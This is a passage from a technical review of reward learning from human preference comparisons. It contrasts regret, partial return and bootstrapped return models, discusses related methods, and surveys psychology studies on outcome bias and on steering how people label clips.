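$$\Delta(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0).$$

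The bootstrapped return, which Marklund and Van Roy propose, leaves out the start state and replaces the optimal value of the end state with the person's own estimate $\hat V$, right or wrong:

$$B(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+\hat V(s_T).$$

Suppose again that an agent must pick up either a fair coin or one that wins only 45% of the time, and then decide whether to bet. Each clip ends once the agent has a coin, so the partial return is 0 in both cases. With a win worth 11, holding the fair coin is worth 0.5, while holding the other is worth 0 because the best choice with that coin is not to bet. Picking up the bad coin therefore has a regret of 0.5 and a change in expected return of −0.5, so both scores reflect the mistake before any coin is tossed.

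In the safe-or-gamble example, the run ends after one choice and nothing follows, so the end states are worth 0. The four scores are then as follows, with the sign of regret reversed so that higher is better throughout:

| Score | Safe | Gamble, won | Gamble, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | +11 | −10 |
| Change in expected return | −0.5 | +10.5 | −10.5 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | +11 | −10 |
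| Negative regret | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only regret gives the winning and losing gambles the same score. The other three scores differ from one another by at most a constant here, so they predict the same answer to every comparison.

The decomposition of the return shows where the difference comes from. Applied to a segment, it gives

$$\Delta(\sigma)=-\text{regret}(\sigma)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_t.$$

In a deterministic environment every luck term is zero, so a smaller regret is the same as a larger change in expected return. In a random environment, the change in expected return still includes luck. By that measure the losing gamble scores 10 points below safe, although gambling was the better decision. Knox and colleagues suggest that this measure may therefore suit people who judge random tasks by what happened.

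### What judgements of decisions reveal

When a judge who never errs compares single runs by partial return, we can't tell whether the gamble is worth taking. If the judge compares them by regret instead, one comparison between the gamble and safe is enough to tell. If a win is worth 11, the judge prefers the gamble to safe whether it wins or loses, and is indifferent between a winning and a losing run. If a win is worth 9, the judge prefers safe to both.

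Knox and colleagues prove in general that the regret model is identifiable. Their argument works because regret has a lowest possible value, zero, whatever the reward function:

1. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments reveal how the judge ranks all the segments.
2. The segments at the top of the ranking have zero regret, so they contain only best actions.
3. Listing the actions in those segments therefore gives all the best actions in each state, which determines the set of optimal policies.
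4. Any reward function that fits the data perfectly produces the same ranking, so it has the same optimal policies.

The proof assumes that the judge prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time, by any margin. It also works when the discount factor is unknown. It fails for the other scores because a segment may rank highest on them through good luck. For example, if segments are ranked by change in expected return, the winning gamble ranks first and the losing one last whether a win is worth 9 or 11.

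Knox and colleagues also compared the two models in 100 simulated deterministic grid worlds, training each on answers it had generated itself. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, with and without noise. This suggests that judgements of decisions would be more informative if people gave them, but the comparison did not test whether they do.

Such judgements reveal less about the outcomes themselves. If a judge gives winning and losing gambles the same score, a learner can infer at most the gamble's mean. The learner could explain the scores by assigning a reward of 0.5 to both outcomes, and it would still choose correctly between the safe option and this gamble. But if the chance of winning fell to 40%, the true mean would be −1.6, and the learner would keep betting because it would still value the gamble at 0.5. The proof guarantees optimal policies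 only in the environment where the person made the judgements.

A judge who scores outcomes with logistic noise reveals the values of winning and losing separately. So luck makes the agent harder to judge, but people's reactions to it can help show what they value. The learner would need to see gambles at several different odds to infer both values from judgements of decisions, as it would from demonstrations.

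### Computing regret

Partial return is easy to compute for any candidate reward function. Regret depends on the optimal values under that function, so a learner would have to solve a new planning problem every time it adjusted its estimate.

Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a given policy $\pi$, they compute $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the expected total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The policy's value for any weights $w$ is then just

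$$Q^\pi(s,a)=w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a).$$

In the example, the expected features of gambling are half a win and half a loss, regardless of the reward for each. The learner stores these expected totals for a collection of policies and approximates $Q^*$ by the value of the best policy in the collection. Knox and colleagues use a smooth version of the maximum so they can adjust the weights by gradient descent.

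The approximation's accuracy depends on which policies the collection contains. If every stored policy plays safe after picking up the fair coin, the learner will value holding that coin at 0, however large the prize. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had tested methods of this kind only in simple grid worlds.

Hejna and colleagues avoid computing regret altogether. They use the soft value functions from the causal entropy approach, in which an optimal policy chooses each action with a probability that depends on its advantage. With a temperature $\alpha$, the relationship is

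$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

They substitute this into the regret model, which gives

$$P(\sigma^1\text{ over }\sigma^2)=F\left(\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^1\mid s_t^1)-\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^2\mid s_t^2)\right),$$

where $F$ is again the logistic curve. The reward function has dropped out. The method, called CPL, adjusts a policy until this formula makes people's answers as probable as possible, and the result is ready to use without any reinforcement learning.

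Suppose a judge prefers the gamble to the safe option 62% of the time, as the regret model predicts when a win is worth 11. The policy that fits best then gambles 62% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1, and 99.3% of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so a gamble gets the same score whether it wins or loses.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL learns the optimal policy when it has unlimited answers from the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term that favours actions in the data.

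CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when the policy received the robot's state directly and the data had few comparisons per segment. With camera images and the same sparse comparisons, it did about as well as a method that first learned a reward function, but it trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. The comparisons were generated from regret, so the results show how well CPL works when its assumption that preferences depend on regret is correct.

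If the judge is swayed by outcomes, CPL makes the same error as a reward model that isn't given the outcome. With $\alpha = 1$, it learns to take the gamble with a 40% chance of winning 1,000 only 40% of the time.

A different objection, from Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, is that an action's optimal advantage assumes the agent will act perfectly afterwards, whatever policy produced the segment. They define regret as $V^*(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy the agent was following. If an agent picks up the fair coin but would then always play safe, the pickup has an optimal advantage of 0 but, by their definition, a regret of 0.5.

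Cho and colleagues warn that if a learner pools runs from good and bad policies without recording the policy used in each run, it may attribute the results of poor decisions to chance. Their method labels each segment with the policy that produced it, and it improved on earlier methods in simulated robot tasks. However, their measure counts some mistakes more than once. In the coin example, it counts a loss of 0.5 for the pickup and another 0.5 for playing safe, although the agent lost only 0.5 in all.

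*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts regret to training language models. It argues that regret is useful even in deterministic text generation, where this confusion between policy and chance doesn't arise.

### When the judge is wrong about the environment

A person must know how the environment works and what the best policy would be to judge decisions by regret. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often lack this knowledge, and that one reason to build AI systems is to help people with decisions they can't make well themselves.

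They describe a robot in a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving to the left edge, and the other shows it taking a longer path towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first clip. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, and the learner knows this and assumes the person does too. If the learner uses the regret model, it will conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

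If a person judging the gamble overestimates the coin's chance of winning, a learner that assumes they know the odds will infer too high a value for a win, just as it would from a demonstration. If the person instead scores finished recordings by their bootstrapped return, the coin has already landed, so their belief about the odds no longer matters. The learner can then recover the correct value from the noise in their answers.

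When recordings are unfinished, the bootstrapped model represents the person's mistaken beliefs in $\hat V$. The person's preference for the left edge then shows that they value the position, so the learner doesn't have to infer that the edge itself is rewarding.

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem makes this precise under two assumptions. First, the person ranks lotteries over endless trajectories by expected total reward, for some reward function. Second, when the person compares two segments, they imagine how each would continue and prefer the one that leads to the better lottery. They must hold the same beliefs about the agent and the environment for both segments. Those beliefs can be wrong, but they must imply that a segment has no effect on how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

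Under these assumptions, some pair $(r,\hat V)$ explains all the person's preferences between segments through the bootstrapped return. Moreover, the $r$ in any such pair ranks lotteries as the person does. The main idea of the proof is that the imagined future gives a segment the value

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\right]+\hat V(s_T),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step that the person imagines in the long run. Beliefs affect $\hat V$ and the constant $\bar r$, but no other part of the reward. Subtracting the same constant from every step doesn't change how endless trajectories compare. For tasks that end, we can treat the end as a final state where the agent stays forever, as long as we shift the reward in that state too.

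The theorem also assumes that people don't learn from what they watch. Someone who saw the robot bump into the left edge would probably stop believing that the grid wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people who are uncertain and update their beliefs, but leave this for future work.

A simulation tested whether a learner could recover the reward from a reasonable amount of data. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid, but only one knew that the walls were solid. Each compared random three-step trajectories by bootstrapped return, with logistic noise. When the two trajectories in a pair always ended in different states, the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. It recovered the same reward function from both people.

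The learner used about 300 comparisons for each value it estimated, which is a lot of data for a problem with only 25 rewards and 25 position values. A person would need 12 to 21 hours to make that many comparisons at the three to five seconds each that Christiano and colleagues reported. Learning was even slower when the position values were larger relative to the rewards.

Learning was faster when both trajectories in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's estimate of the future then cancels out. The advantage was greatest when the position values were large. These pairs also make the partial return model correct for people who judge by bootstrapped return, because only the rewards inside the segments can affect their answers.

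The bootstrapped return model removes the effect of a person's wrong beliefs about the future from the inferred reward, but the person's opinion of a run still depends on chance. In the safe-or-gamble example, error-free comparisons of single runs are as uninformative as they were with partial return. The learner needs longer runs that mix wins and losses, or comparisons with noise of a known form.

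### When the learner assumes the wrong model

A learner may not know which score people use. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens for each combination of the score people use and the score the learner assumes. In the table below, "yes" means that unlimited data of the right kind would lead to a reward function that matches the person's preferences. If people judge by regret, the learner also has to know the true transition probabilities.

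| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The most robust choice is to assume that people judge by bootstrapped return, because this model includes partial return as the special case where $\hat V$ is zero everywhere. It can also fit judgements based on regret, by treating the advantages as rewards. But if those advantages are based on wrong beliefs, no choice of $\hat V$ removes the error. A reward learned this way is also reliable only in the environment the person had in mind.

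"No" in the table means that the learner can fail, and Marklund and Van Roy give an example for each case. In their example for assuming regret, an agent can stay in a good state or move to a bad one. Staying gives slightly less reward than moving, but every step in the bad state gives much less than either. A person who compares one-step clips by partial return will slightly favour moving. A learner that assumes regret will infer that moving is the better decision, and its agent will leave the good state.

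A learner that assumes people judge segments by partial return can infer the wrong reward if people also consider where a segment ends. Suppose two actions are available in the same state. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a position worth 1, and the second gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a position worth −1. Adding each reward to the value of the end position gives bootstrapped returns of 1 and −0.5, so people who judge by bootstrapped return will tend to prefer the first action. If this pair is common enough in the data, the learner will assign the first action the higher reward, although the second action's reward is higher. The inferred reward therefore depends on which segments the researchers showed.

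### Mistaking advantage or value for reward

Most systems assume that people judge by partial return, so it matters how much damage this assumption does when people judge differently. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret. The learner fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's answers. These numbers are the optimal advantages, which the learner wrongly treats as rewards.

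They prove that this mistake is harmless if the learner gets the advantages exactly right. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and an agent gets 0 only by always choosing a best action. So the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, with or without chance and for any discount factor. In the example, the agent would receive −0.5 for playing safe and 0 for gambling, win or lose. It could also learn faster than from the true reward, because each step's reward immediately shows whether the action was good.

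In practice, the learned numbers contain errors. One dangerous error is a constant added to every step, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't rule out, as with partial return. If the best action in each state gets 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that can walk in circles will never finish its task. If it gets −0.1, the agent might end the task too early.

As a remedy, Knox and colleagues tried including segments that end early, with the reward after the end set to 0. In 30 simulated grid worlds, this moved the highest learned reward in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

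They also compared treating the learned advantages as rewards with choosing the action with the highest advantage, which needs no further training. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could gain reward by going in circles and whether the best policy finished the task. They caution that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing is still common, so their results don't make it safe to rely on the partial return model.

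*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a much more worrying result when people judge by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return. If the learner gives each state a reward, and the data compare single steps from the same starting state and link all the states together, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant. The learner therefore treats a good position as something the person wants in itself.

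Their main example has three states. An agent in the first state receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. If it succeeds, it moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the first state.

Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. An agent that always moves on earns 0.97 per step on average, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the intermediate state is very valuable, because the agent needs 100 attempts on average to reach it and is then one step from the goal. If we set the value of the first state to 0, the intermediate state is worth 97.1 and the goal 99.0. The two policies then earn the following averages per step:

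| What the agent receives as reward | Always moves on | Stays in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.97 |
| Value | 1.92 | 97.1 |

An agent trained on the values will stay in the intermediate state forever. Even a small error is enough to cause this, because if the learned reward is correct everywhere else, the agent will stay once the intermediate state's reward rises from −1 to just over 0.99, about 1% of the reward at the goal.

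Both results hold because advantage depends on the state the agent came from and value does not. An agent that receives value as its reward is rewarded again for every step it stays in a good position. Advantage compares the value after an action with the value before it, so an agent can't gain by staying in a good position or repeatedly returning to it. In the example, staying has a negative advantage because it delays the goal.

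A reward that includes luck can be as safe here as advantage. Each step's change in expected return includes luck, but its average for each action is still the advantage. A learner that could see both the old and the new state could therefore use this change as its reward without altering which policies are optimal.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make it dangerous to confuse value with reward. Some states must give a high reward but be hard to visit often, and others must have a high value and be easy to visit often but give a reward well below average. They point to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to pass a ladder to get a key. In earlier experiments by Ibarz and co-authors, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, so we don't know how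 common such severe failures are in realistic tasks.

### Judging by the policy on display

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a score that requires less knowledge than regret. It is a form of bootstrapped return in which the person estimates how the agent they are watching will do if it carries on in the same way, so they don't need to know the best policy. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

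$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the person's estimate of what the last action and everything after it will bring. The formula includes the discount factor $\gamma$ because it affects how much this estimate matters.

With $L$ at 1, the person judges a single action without knowing how it turned out. The gamble then scores 0.5 whether it won or lost, as long as the person knows the odds. A person who thinks the coin wins 60% of the time would score it at 2.6. Longer segments rely less on such estimates but include more luck. Assmus and colleagues show this trade-off in a bound on the error in estimating a policy's value:

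$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ is the total number of steps that people watch, and $\nu$ is the largest error in their estimates. The first term grows with $L$ because the same viewing time covers fewer segments, so chance averages out less. The second term shrinks as $L$ grows because errors about a more distant future count for less. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of feedback, which is consistent with the bound.

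SP3O trains the agent directly from people's preferences, without learning a reward function. It collects many answers about each pair of segments and estimates the difference between the segments' scores from the share of answers favouring each one. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to that difference. In our example, a winning gamble beats safe by 11 and a losing one trails it by 10, so on average the updates favour gambling by the correct 0.5. Assmus and colleagues prove that the expected update points in the right direction if people's estimates are correct and the agent hasn't changed since the segments were recorded.

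When outcomes are random, the sizes of the differences between segments are essential. In a test with a language model, Assmus and colleagues recorded only which segment was better, as +1 or −1. In a random environment, this would amount to counting how often each option did better, and training would steer the agent away from the 40% chance of winning 1,000.

In three simulated robot tasks, SP3O did better on the longest runs than three other methods that learn without a reward model, for at least one segment length. But the simulated judges did not have to guess the future, because the researchers set $\hat Q$ to the rewards that the agent went on to collect in the same run, including any that came from luck.

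The method also needs new feedback throughout training. In experiments with 1,000-step runs and 50-step segments, each of the 100 updates used 900 pairs, with 50 answers per pair. That comes to 4.5 million answers, which is practical to collect from a program but not from people.

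## Do people judge decisions or outcomes?

Someone who judges only decisions should rate a gamble the same whether it wins or loses. Psychologists test whether people do this by describing the same decision with different results and asking how good the decision was.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the odds both times.

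Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the gap smaller. The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

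Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 1.36 points (1.10 standard deviations) when the physician made the decision and 0.86 points (0.77 standard deviations) when the patient did. The original study found gaps of 0.53 and 0.21 standard deviations, but the designs differ, so the sizes are hard to compare. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, unlike the students in 1988, though some may have taken the question to be about the risks of surgery in general.

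Baron and Hershey also tested simple bets, where 40 students knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. In one problem, a man could take $100 or a 50% chance of $200, and he learned how the bet turned out even if he didn't take it. The students rated his decision from −30 to 30:

| Choice | Result of the bet | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Won $200 | 3.0 |
| Bet | Won nothing | −8.9 |
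| Sure $100 | Would have won $200 | 12.4 |
| Sure $100 | Would have won nothing | 18.1 |

The students' ratings reflected both the decision and the result. Losing the bet lowered the rating by 11.9 points, but the students rated even the winning bet below the sure $100, although it paid more. The two options have the same mean payoff, so the students probably disliked the risk.

In the last two rows, the man received $100 either way, but the students thought less of his choice when the bet would have won. Partial return, regret and the other scores leave out this effect. Something similar could happen when a person compares a safe run with a winning gamble, because the recording of the gamble shows what the safe agent could have won.

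Outcomes also affect whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing which deck of cards to draw from for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. Some students read that the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. But when the classmate lost both times, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the classmate choose again and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar result by König-Kersting and co-authors, who found that outcomes affected people's trust in financial agents even when investment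 results were random.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a judge watching our gamble knows only that the coin wins either 30% or 70% of the time, and considers these equally likely. After seeing one loss, the judge should put the chance of the worse coin at 70%. The estimated chance of winning falls from 50% to 42%, and the gamble's estimated mean falls from 0.5 to about −1.2. Preferring the safe option to a gamble that lost can therefore be reasonable for a person who compares recordings without knowing the odds, and is outcome bias only for someone who knows them.

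### Luck on the football pitch

Equally good performances that differ only in luck are hard to find outside the laboratory. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, found a case in football. They compared shots that went in off the goalpost with shots from similar places on the pitch that hit the post and stayed out. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Don't confuse luck with skill when rewarding performance*, the two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance.

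The players who scored got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The effect was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was not yet established. Some of the higher ratings may reflect the goal itself, since a match rating can reasonably include the player's contribution to the score. The extra playing time is better evidence of outcome bias, because a manager choosing a team should care about how well the player will do next.

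Other studies have found similar results. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it. In the experiments in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), people gave too much credit to skill and effort and too little to chance.

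### How much bias is too much?

The psychology experiments suggest that people's judgements often mix decisions with outcomes. We can describe such a judge by adding part of the luck to the negative regret:

$$\text{score}(\sigma)=-\text{regret}(\sigma)+\kappa\sum_t L_t.$$

With $\kappa$ at 0, the judge considers only decisions. With $\kappa$ at 1, the score is the change in expected return.

In our example, safe scores −0.5 and a losing gamble scores $-10.5\kappa$. A judge who never makes mistakes will prefer the losing gamble only if $\kappa$ is below $0.5/10.5$, or about 0.05. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the judge answers every comparison between these recordings the same way as someone who judges entirely by outcomes. A small bias can have this effect because the luck is so much larger than the difference between the decisions. If safe were 20 points worse than the gamble on average, the judge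 would choose correctly even if $\kappa$ were 1.

We can't estimate $\kappa$ from the ratings in the psychology experiments, because we don't know how many rating points a dollar or a year of life is worth to the raters. The participants also rated one decision at a time, whereas reward learning usually relies on comparisons.

### Preferences in a task without chance

Knox and colleagues tested their regret model on comparisons collected from people. In their task, a delivery van moves around a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares have a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Participants recruited online learned these amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips.

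The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted the answers by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, on data they had not used to fit the model:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
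|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Some of the error may come from the task, which the researchers designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would often struggle to find the best route.

A second test supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. The researchers looked only at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, so partial return could not explain why people's answers varied. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

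The regret model also learned better from small datasets. When trained on about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

These results are good evidence that people don't judge by partial return. They can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because the van always goes where the driver steers it. Without chance, regret and change in expected return give the same answers. Someone who prefers the van that drove towards the destination may approve of the driver's choices or may just like where the van ended up.

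Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the interface can influence which they do.

### Showing people a score or teaching them to calculate it

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether such influence works. They taught everyone the same rewards, then tried to change how different groups used those rewards when comparing clips, not what people wanted. They used the term "target model" for the preference model they wanted a group to follow.

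The table shows how many answers a noiseless version of the target model predicted correctly, with and without steering:

| Method | People per group | Target model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
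| Train, then change the task | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, with random tunnels | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first four experiments, which involved no chance, regret predicted the unsteered groups' answers better than partial return did. This agrees with the earlier data from Knox and colleagues.

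In the first experiment, the researchers showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use it. Both displays had a large effect, and the rewards learned from the answers generally led to better driving. But this was only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires already having the reward function.

Training people avoids this problem. They learned to calculate one of the scores, practised comparing clips with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs on their own. The researchers also changed the question to match the training, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far", so the effect could come partly from the wording. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the choices their score implied, people trained on regret averaged 6.3, compared with 4.2 for those trained on partial return.

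Training on regret also improved the learned rewards, but training on partial return did not, even though people followed it closely. The researchers suspected that the data had too few clips that ended early to rule out a constant added to every reward. When they added 50 artificial comparisons that included such clips, the results improved.

The regret training taught people to add the score so far to the most the van could still earn, and to prefer the path with the higher total. The researchers chose this rule to keep the calculation simple. It matched regret in a task without chance, but a van that reached a good position by luck would get credit for it, so the training didn't teach people to ignore luck. The experiment shows that people can learn to consider where a clip leaves the agent, which is a different skill from judging a decision separately from its result.

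Training also carried over only partly to a new task. After learning the scores with the delivery van, people compared clips from a spaceship task with different rewards. The partial return group still followed its training, but the regret group's answers fitted regret no better than the untrained group's did. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, so the researchers suspect that the calculation and the second task together were tiring. Even so, both kinds of training improved the rewards learned in the new task.

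In the experiments with displayed scores, training on the same task and changed questions, people's answers fitted each model best in the group steered towards that model. The researchers argue that the interventions did not simply help people understand the rewards, because better understanding would have made their answers fit both models better.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes almost no effort and doesn't require people to calculate anything. The researchers asked one group the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The outcome question moved answers significantly towards partial return. The decision question had no significant effect, perhaps because answers to the neutral question already fitted regret fairly well.

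The small groups are a reason for caution, and so is the number of people excluded. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants, mostly using the same kinds of checks as in the earlier study. For the decision question, they removed 13 of 22 and could not find a tenth suitable person before the pool of participants might have changed, so they used nine in every group. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well and may be better than most at telling a good decision from a good result.

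### The experiment with random tunnels

The last experiment added chance. When the van entered a tunnel, it came out of another tunnel chosen at random, without penalty. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination, because the van might come out much closer, but a bad one nearby, because the van would probably end up farther away. Regret and change in expected return could therefore conflict.

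Ten people answered each of three questions, and each person compared 50 pairs of clips. The neutral question was again "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage people to judge decisions, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to the rewards and where the van ended up.

Measured by the loss, both new questions moved answers slightly towards their target models, but neither shift was close to significant. If the wording made no difference, shifts at least this large would occur 41% of the time for the decision question and 88% of the time for the other. Measured by correct predictions, the decision question moved answers away from regret, with the share predicted correctly falling from 65.9% to 61.2%.

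The only significant shift was unintended. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to results, but it made people's answers fit regret better than the neutral question did. The shift is listed as significant at the 5% level in the paper's main text and at the 1% level in an appendix. Perhaps some people took "to start with" to mean choosing a path before knowing where the tunnel would lead. The shift could also be a coincidence. With two new questions and two models, there were four comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would reach the 5% level by chance about 19% of the time.

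The effects on the learned rewards were mixed too. With the change-in-expected-return model, answers to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" led to near-optimal driving more often than answers to the neutral question. With the regret model, they did better in larger datasets but the same or worse in smaller ones. The researchers judged these differences from graphs rather than with statistical tests.

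With so few people, the experiment could only have detected large effects. If all 500 answers in each group were independent and a model predicted about 65% of them, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 8.5 points. But each person gave 50 answers, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. With a correlation of only 0.05 between them, 500 answers would contain as much information as about 145 independent ones, and the shift would have to be nearly 16 points for the same chance of detection. Using the same pairs in every group helps somewhat, but the experiment could still easily miss a shift of a few points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift would require about 1,400 independent answers per question.

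Probably even fewer answers could help distinguish the two models, which differ only when a clip includes a tunnel. With the neutral question, change in expected return predicted 67.8% of answers and regret predicted 65.9%. That gap is no more than about ten answers, which is too few to tell which one people use by default.

The rule for removing participants could also hide the effect. The researchers removed anyone who preferred a clip that ended with the van hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This makes sense when the driver controls where the van goes. But in an example the paper uses to explain the models, a tunnel can drop the van onto a sheep. Someone who judged only decisions might prefer that clip if entering the tunnel was the right choice, and the rule would then remove them for judging the way the decision question was meant to encourage.

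These results show that asking people to judge decisions doesn't guarantee that they will, though wording may still have an effect when chance is involved. In psychology experiments, Baron and Hershey explicitly asked about the quality of the thinking, and outcomes still affected the answers.

### Asking for both kinds of judgement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement and learning from them together. Judgements of outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

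Suppose the judge in our example makes no mistakes. When asked about outcomes, the judge prefers a winning run to the safe option, and the safe option to a losing run. When asked about decisions, the judge prefers the gamble to the safe option. The outcome judgements show that a win is worth more than 0 and a loss less than 0. The decision judgement shows that the average of the two is above 0. A learner could infer from both kinds of judgement that the gamble is better, and could no longer give winning and losing the same reward.

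Even together, these answers don't determine how much each outcome is worth. Rewards of +1 for a win and −0.5 for a loss fit all the answers just as well as the true rewards of +11 and −10, so the learner would still need answers about decisions at several different odds.

The approach also requires people to answer the two questions differently, which the tunnel experiment didn't establish. A more direct test could borrow Aiyer and colleagues' design. One group would see the van enter a tunnel and come out near the destination, and another would see it come out of the same tunnel far away. Both would compare that clip with the same alternative and say which showed the better decision. If people knew the odds and judged only the decision, the two groups would give the same answers on average, so any reliable difference between the groups would measure how much luck still affected their judgments.

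## How can an error be told from bad luck?

Luck can distort feedback by affecting which runs get reviewed, because people tend to investigate failures rather than successes. Suppose an agent faces our safe-or-gamble choice 100 times, correctly gambles every time, and loses about 50 of the gambles. If reviewers look only at the losses and always say that the agent should have played safe, the learner receives about 50 corrections from "gamble" to "safe" and none in the other direction.

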